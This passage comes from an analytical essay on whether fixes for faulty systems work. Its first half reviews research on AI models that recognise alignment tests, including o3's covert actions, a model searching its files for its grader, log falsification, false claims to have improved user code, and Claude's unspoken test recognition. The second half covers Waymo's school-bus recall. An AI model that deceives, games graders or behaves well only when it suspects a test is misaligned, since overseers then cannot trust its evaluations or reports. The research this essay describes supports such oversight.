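The researchers looked for the second by counting the runs in which the model's reasoning clearly said that it was facing a test of its honesty or alignment. The rate was about 2% for o3 before the training and about 5% afterwards. They then edited the reasoning to see whether awareness affected behaviour. When they took runs that mentioned a test and removed the mention, covert action rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such a mention into runs without one, it fell from 24% to 18%. (Hobbhahn says "eval awareness" when giving the first pair of figures, but OpenAI's account makes clear that covert behaviour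 was what rose.)

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement is in doubt. o3's rate of covert action fell by 12.6 percentage points, while the share of runs in which it voiced awareness of being tested rose by about 3 points. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in all of those additional runs without that awareness, they would explain only about a quarter of the fall. If awareness lowers covert action by 11 points in the runs where it occurs, as in the first editing experiment, they explain about 3% of the fall. Hobbhahn also thinks the rise in awareness very likely can't explain the whole improvement.

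Awareness that the model doesn't mention could explain more of the improvement. In the first experiment, covert action was slightly more than half as common with the mention of a test as without it. If o3 recognised none of the tests before the training and silently recognised all of them afterwards, an effect of that size would lower its rate of covert action from 13% to about 7%. That is a little under half of the improvement, so something else would have to explain the rest. But the edited runs may not be typical of o3 after its training. If the training rewarded honesty mainly in scenarios that the model took for tests, it could have made good behaviour depend more on suspecting a test, and recognition could then account for nearly all of the fall. The measured effects make this unlikely but don't rule it out.

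A further test used conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of 55%, compared with 97% for o3 in the 26 evaluations. OpenAI warns that it measured the two differently and says it does not fully understand the gap, but suggests test recognition as one possible cause. Another possible cause is that the training worked less well on this everyday kind of deception, which would make the repair real but narrower than it looked. In either case, a company deciding whether to use the method in a chatbot should give more weight to the 55% figure.

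### Reasoning about graders

OpenAI returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Metagaming is its term for reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored when the scoring or monitoring isn't part of the scenario. It is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about whether a monitor will catch it without asking whether the situation is a test.

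This reasoning became more common during a part of o3's training that was meant only to improve its abilities. The share of alignment test runs in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment scenarios. In some runs the model searched its files for the program that would grade it. Training against covert action is therefore not the only source of this awareness, and a developer can't avoid the problem just by choosing a different fix.

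OpenAI compared the model at the end of this stage with the released o3, which had also gone through alignment training. In a scenario where the model could falsify safety logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. These drops suggest a successful repair, but OpenAI says it is still working on a way to tell whether the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. In a different scenario, where a high test score would prevent the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%, so more metagaming doesn't always come with better behaviour.

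OpenAI also warns that when developers repeatedly turn misbehaviour caught in real use into tests and train until the model passes, the process may favour models that are good at judging whether anyone is watching. Such models misbehave where nobody catches them, so those cases never become tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more extreme example than o3. It mentioned being tested in 54% of Apollo's runs by Hobbhahn's strictest measure, and in 80% by the next strictest. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two released models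 that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of its blackmail scenarios. Its almost perfect score on those scenarios therefore has at least two possible explanations besides a general repair: the model recognised the test, or it had learned from the near-copies.

### Awareness that the model does not mention

Counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test gives only a minimum for how often it suspects one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the possibility unasked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. The unprompted figures alone would suggest that awareness was disappearing. The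 figures from direct questioning don't establish how often the models recognised a test during the interaction, because a model may work out the answer only when someone asks.

Several groups have therefore tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that puts this activity into words. In runs of the blackmail test where Claude chose not to blackmail and never mentioned a test, the descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This suggests that Claude may have recognised the test, but a description of something the model didn't say is hard to check.

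*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores a model's internal state. At its best layer, the probe distinguished test prompts from real conversations in every model, with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the probe barely predicted which answers did show signs. The probe may have detected awareness that the models did not express, or it may have detected differences between test questions and ordinary chat that a model can register without concluding that it is being tested.

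To check such methods, researchers need a model for which they already know when it believes it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues tried to build one from the open model Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of AI models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning. The model used the sign in less than 1% of answers when told that it was not being evaluated. On one set of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5.0% of answers when given no hint and 94.3% when told that it was being evaluated.

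They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared. The best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. The best result was 0.72 for a method that translates internal activity into likely words, and 0.63 for one that trains a second model to answer questions about the activity. On one of the four sets, none of these methods did clearly better than chance. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best of many variants.

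The sign used in the test may be a poor label for awareness. The model's use of it depended mostly on whether a prompt was formatted like an exam question, and hardly changed when a request was suspicious. In the blackmail-type scenarios, the model used the sign in only 0.4% of answers, even when told that it was being evaluated. The poor label may explain some of the failures. Still, nobody has shown that these methods can reliably detect unspoken awareness in a single conversation, so a developer can't yet use them to certify that a repaired model passed without suspecting a test.

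### How much evidence is left

Hobbhahn says that tests now provide "much lower signal" and that it is unclear how much lower. Lower is not zero, and the likelihood ratio makes the difference easy to see. In the invented example near the start, a system passed the fresh test 90% of the time after a general repair and 30% of the time after a narrow one, a ratio of 3. Suppose the model recognizes the test with probability a, whichever repair it had, and always passes when it does. The ratio is then

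(a + (1 − a) × 0.9) / (a + (1 − a) × 0.3)

| Chance that the model recognizes the test | Chance of a pass after a general repair | Chance of a pass after a narrow repair | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

A pass still provides some evidence about the repair unless the model is certain to recognise the test. As long as the model can still fail, a failure is just as strong evidence of a narrow repair as it would be if the model never recognised the test. Recognition reduces the failure rate by the same proportion after both kinds of repair, so a failure is still seven times as likely after a narrow repair as after the other kind (a ratio of 0.7 to 0.1).

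If the model recognises test cases more or less at random, the tester can compensate by running more of them. A narrowly repaired model that fails 10% of the cases it doesn't recognise has a 12% chance of passing 20 such cases. If it recognises half of all cases, the tester needs about 41 to get the same assurance. But recognition probably isn't random. A model may recognise every scenario of a certain type, including all the ones tempting enough to reveal the fault, and then running more cases of that type doesn't help.

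The table also assumes that the fix didn't affect how often the model recognises tests. If a fix left the fault in place but taught the model to recognise 95% of tests, the model would pass about 97% of the time. A generally repaired model that recognises half of them would pass 95% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is close to 1, so a pass can't help us choose between the two explanations. The increase in awareness during OpenAI's training therefore matters more than its modest size suggests.

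Awareness may affect behaviour less than these figures suggest. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing spoken awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Awareness can also make a model behave worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought they were testing its limits. In such cases, a safety test could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

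Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, give another reason not to dismiss a test that the model recognises. A model may be suspicious because the environment looks fake, for example when a simulated tool returns an implausible result, or because the task is unusual. If people also bring that unusual task to the model in real use, it will be suspicious there too, so its behaviour in the test will still be representative. This reason applies most to repairs of faults that users have already met, such as flattery, because a request for flattery is as odd in a real conversation as in a test. It applies much less to Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, since the company had never seen anything comparable in real use.

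Better simulation can make test environments harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and message patterns of Anthropic's coding assistant, and the best model they tested could tell the simulated everyday tasks from real ones only 62% of the time. Models could still pick out the scenarios that invited sabotage, often because the stakes were so high.

OpenAI has since gone further by reusing real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last answer from recent ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, while it recognised some traditional tests almost every time. The similar rates for replayed and real conversations are reassuring even if the model sometimes suspects a test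 without reporting it, because a replayed conversation contains very little that could reveal it is a test.

This would be a good way to check whether a fix for a common fault such as sycophancy has worked, provided the developer hadn't also used those conversations to make it. OpenAI's predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the method can't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. For rarer faults, developers still have to invent situations that would tempt a model to misbehave, and those are often the easiest for it to recognise as tests.

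## Driving software: fixes judged by what happened on the road

A driverless car on a public road meets situations its developer did not choose, and there is no test for it to recognise. After the developer fixes a fault and updates the whole fleet, later trips provide new evidence of whether the fix worked. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, updated its fleet after its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm (a folding stop sign), and wait until the bus moves off.

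### The fault and the fix

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first investigation of these incidents on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the event that prompted it. On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety driver stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off.

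The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all its buses. The cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 12 times when the district complained to the company on 29 October, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that companies file when they recall a product. Its cars already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The software could now classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on. The fix gave waiting priority over clearing the way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, after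 what it calls "successful validation", which the form does not describe.

Waymo could thus name a cause, which developers of chatbots usually can't. A general repair of this fault would stop cars from driving off when the software classifies them as being in the way, but they might still pass school buses for other reasons. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 passes by 14 November, starting in the first week of school in August, before most cars had the faulty release. So Waymo had not linked at least seven of these to the fault. The November release included other improvements for school buses, which may have been meant for such cases.

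### What happened after the fix

On 5 November, the day installation began, Waymo told Austin ISD that it had updated its software to improve how its cars behaved around school buses. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five passes had occurred since that assurance, so the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But the latest of the five was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so some or all of those cars may still have had the old software. The district had good reason to complain that the assurance was premature, but these five passes are poor evidence that the fix had failed.

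The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when school buses were running. That would have prevented the passes, whatever was wrong with the software, much as blocking the word "gorilla" prevented the label. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, and that on 4 December the district showed the company a pass that happened after 17 November.

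Reports of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses in Austin continued after the recall. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* mentions videos from 11, 12 and 19 December. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, lists two passes in January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It later added one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

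| Date | Event | Stage of the November fix |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that contained the fault | Before |
| 22 September | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Atlanta | Before |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first investigation | Before |
| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the fix | During |
| 5 to 14 November | Austin records five more passes, for a total of 19 | During |
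| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix | Complete |
| By 4 December | Austin reports another pass | After |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | After |
| 11, 12 and 19 December | Austin records three more passes | After |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Austin records two more passes | After |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its investigation | After |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes an Austin school bus | After |
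| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate | After |

The recall in December was not a second fix. It was the formal report of the change that Waymo had finished installing in November.

The incident on 12 January shows how a car could still drive past a stopped school bus after the stated cause was gone. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

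Waymo may have fully repaired the fault it described, since the car did stop and seems to have moved only after an assistant gave it a wrong answer. But the case counts against any claim that Waymo's cars, together with the people who assist them, now reliably wait for school buses. A child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the mistake comes from the software or the assistant.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

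On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

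Austin's record looks quite different, with 19 passes before the fix was complete and seven dated or reported afterwards. NHTSA must therefore have counted many incidents missing from the district's public record, presumably including some that Waymo reported itself.

The cars could still have improved even if most of the incidents happened after the fix. The period since November 2025 is much longer than the time the faulty software was in wide use, and the fleet has been driving more. A fair comparison divides the number of incidents in each period by the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities to fail.

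Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo later put the total at 170.7 million up to December and 220.6 million up to March 2026. If the cars drove at a steady pace within each quarter, they covered about 23 million miles between 1 October and 17 November and about 71 million from then until the end of March. The incident counts in this table are invented because NHTSA's are confidential.

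| | 1 October to 17 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 to 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles in all cities (estimated) | 23 million | 71 million |
| Incidents (invented) | 40 | 60 |
| Incidents per million miles | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Here 60 of the 100 incidents come after the fix, yet the rate has fallen by about half. If about 76 had come after the fix, the rate would have stayed the same, and if 90 had, it would have almost tripled. NHTSA's "majority" could be any share above one half, so we can't tell from it whether the rate rose or fell.

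Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because a car can't pass a stopped school bus at midnight or in the school holidays. If the cars met half as many stopped buses per mile in the later period, the improvement in the table would disappear. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the figure needed, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's chief safety officer has publicly given a much vaguer figure, saying that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

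Holidays also affect the Austin comparison. The 19 passes in the 13 weeks up to 17 November averaged about 1.5 a week. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion column, gives a total of 25 by about 10 February, so there were six in the next 12 weeks, or 0.5 a week. If Thanksgiving and the winter break took up three of those weeks, the later rate was about 0.7 per school week, and the drop was a little over half instead of two thirds. Because the numbers are small, there would then be about a 6% chance of seeing so few passes in the later period even if the rate had not changed.

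### Publicity and overlapping updates

A count of incidents can grow because people start looking for them. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it listed one incident, which it had learned about from the news. In December it asked Waymo for every complaint, field report and citation from the past three years. It also defined the behaviour broadly enough to include passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm. This request was bound to raise the known total, even if the cars drove as before. If Waymo also began monitoring its cars more closely for this behaviour, it would have caught a larger share of the later incidents than of the earlier ones.

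Austin's count is less open to this objection. The district installed its cameras in 2016, and they record violations by both human drivers and driverless vehicles. Unlike OpenAI's live measurement of GPT-5, the count doesn't depend on a company judging its own product. But the cameras cover only one city, and the count doesn't separate violations by cause.

It is also hard to tell which update caused an improvement. According to the column in School Transportation News, Austin's director of transportation offered Waymo tests with school buses in a parking lot in early December, and the company updated its software again a couple of weeks later. Any improvement since then could come from the November fix, the December update or later changes, including better instructions for remote assistants. NHTSA asked Waymo to list every relevant change since March 2020, with dates and software versions,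 and any it expected to make in the next 120 days. If investigators knew which version a car was running during each incident, they could at least separate cars that had the fix from cars that didn't have it yet.

The agency had already faced this problem with Tesla. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and checks. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query because of crashes in updated cars and the results of its own early tests. The following month, it counted 20 such crashes. Drivers had to switch on part of the remedy and could easily switch it off. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns.

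We can't tell from twenty crashes whether the remedy helped unless we also know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after it. NHTSA's tests avoided this problem by comparing the old and new software under the same conditions. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the two versions in when the warnings began. This is direct evidence of a gap in the remedy, though it doesn't show how many crashes the gap caused. The inquiry was still open in late 2025.

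A similar test for Waymo would put the old and new software through the same staged encounters with school buses. This would be a good way to check the cause Waymo named, but it probably would not have revealed the failure of 12 January unless the testers had included the remote assistants.

### Reduced or removed

Waymo has mostly responded to its critics by talking about rates. A spokesperson told CBS News in January that the company had seen "material improvement" since the update, and its chief safety officer said its cars did better around school buses than human drivers did. In November 2026, Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

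A lower failure rate is a real benefit even if some failures recur, because children in Austin would face fewer passes. The passes after 17 November are compatible with a lower rate, but even one contradicts the claim that Waymo had removed the problem, provided that it is the kind of failure the company said it had removed. To refute the claim that Waymo had reduced the problem, critics would need to show that the rate had stayed the same or risen.

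Waymo's cars could have been better than human drivers before the fix, or could still be worse after it, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the fix worked. The column in School Transportation News compares Waymo's 25 violations in Austin with about 8,000 by all drivers. Dividing by the number of vehicles gives one violation for every four Waymo cars and one for every 263 ordinary vehicles, so the column concludes that Waymo's rate is 65 times as high. This is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. The fleet's mileage in late 2025 works out at roughly 1,100 miles per car per week, perhaps four or five times what a private car covers. Adjusting for that would still leave Waymo's rate about 14 times as high. The true ratio depends on how many stopped buses each group encountered, so neither the column's figure nor Waymo's claim to be superior is well supported.

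The best evidence of improvement Waymo has offered is that it has received no citations since March, if that is correct. Austin had about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation gives an upper bound of about 0.15 passes a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This assumes that the district was still enforcing the law in the same way and that Waymo was driving there at least as much as before.

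Even then, the record would not prove that the passes have stopped for good. At 0.15 a week, Austin would still see about five passes in a 36-week school year. Citations also cover only what a camera or police officer catches, and Waymo's monitoring found a pass in September 2025 that never led to a citation.
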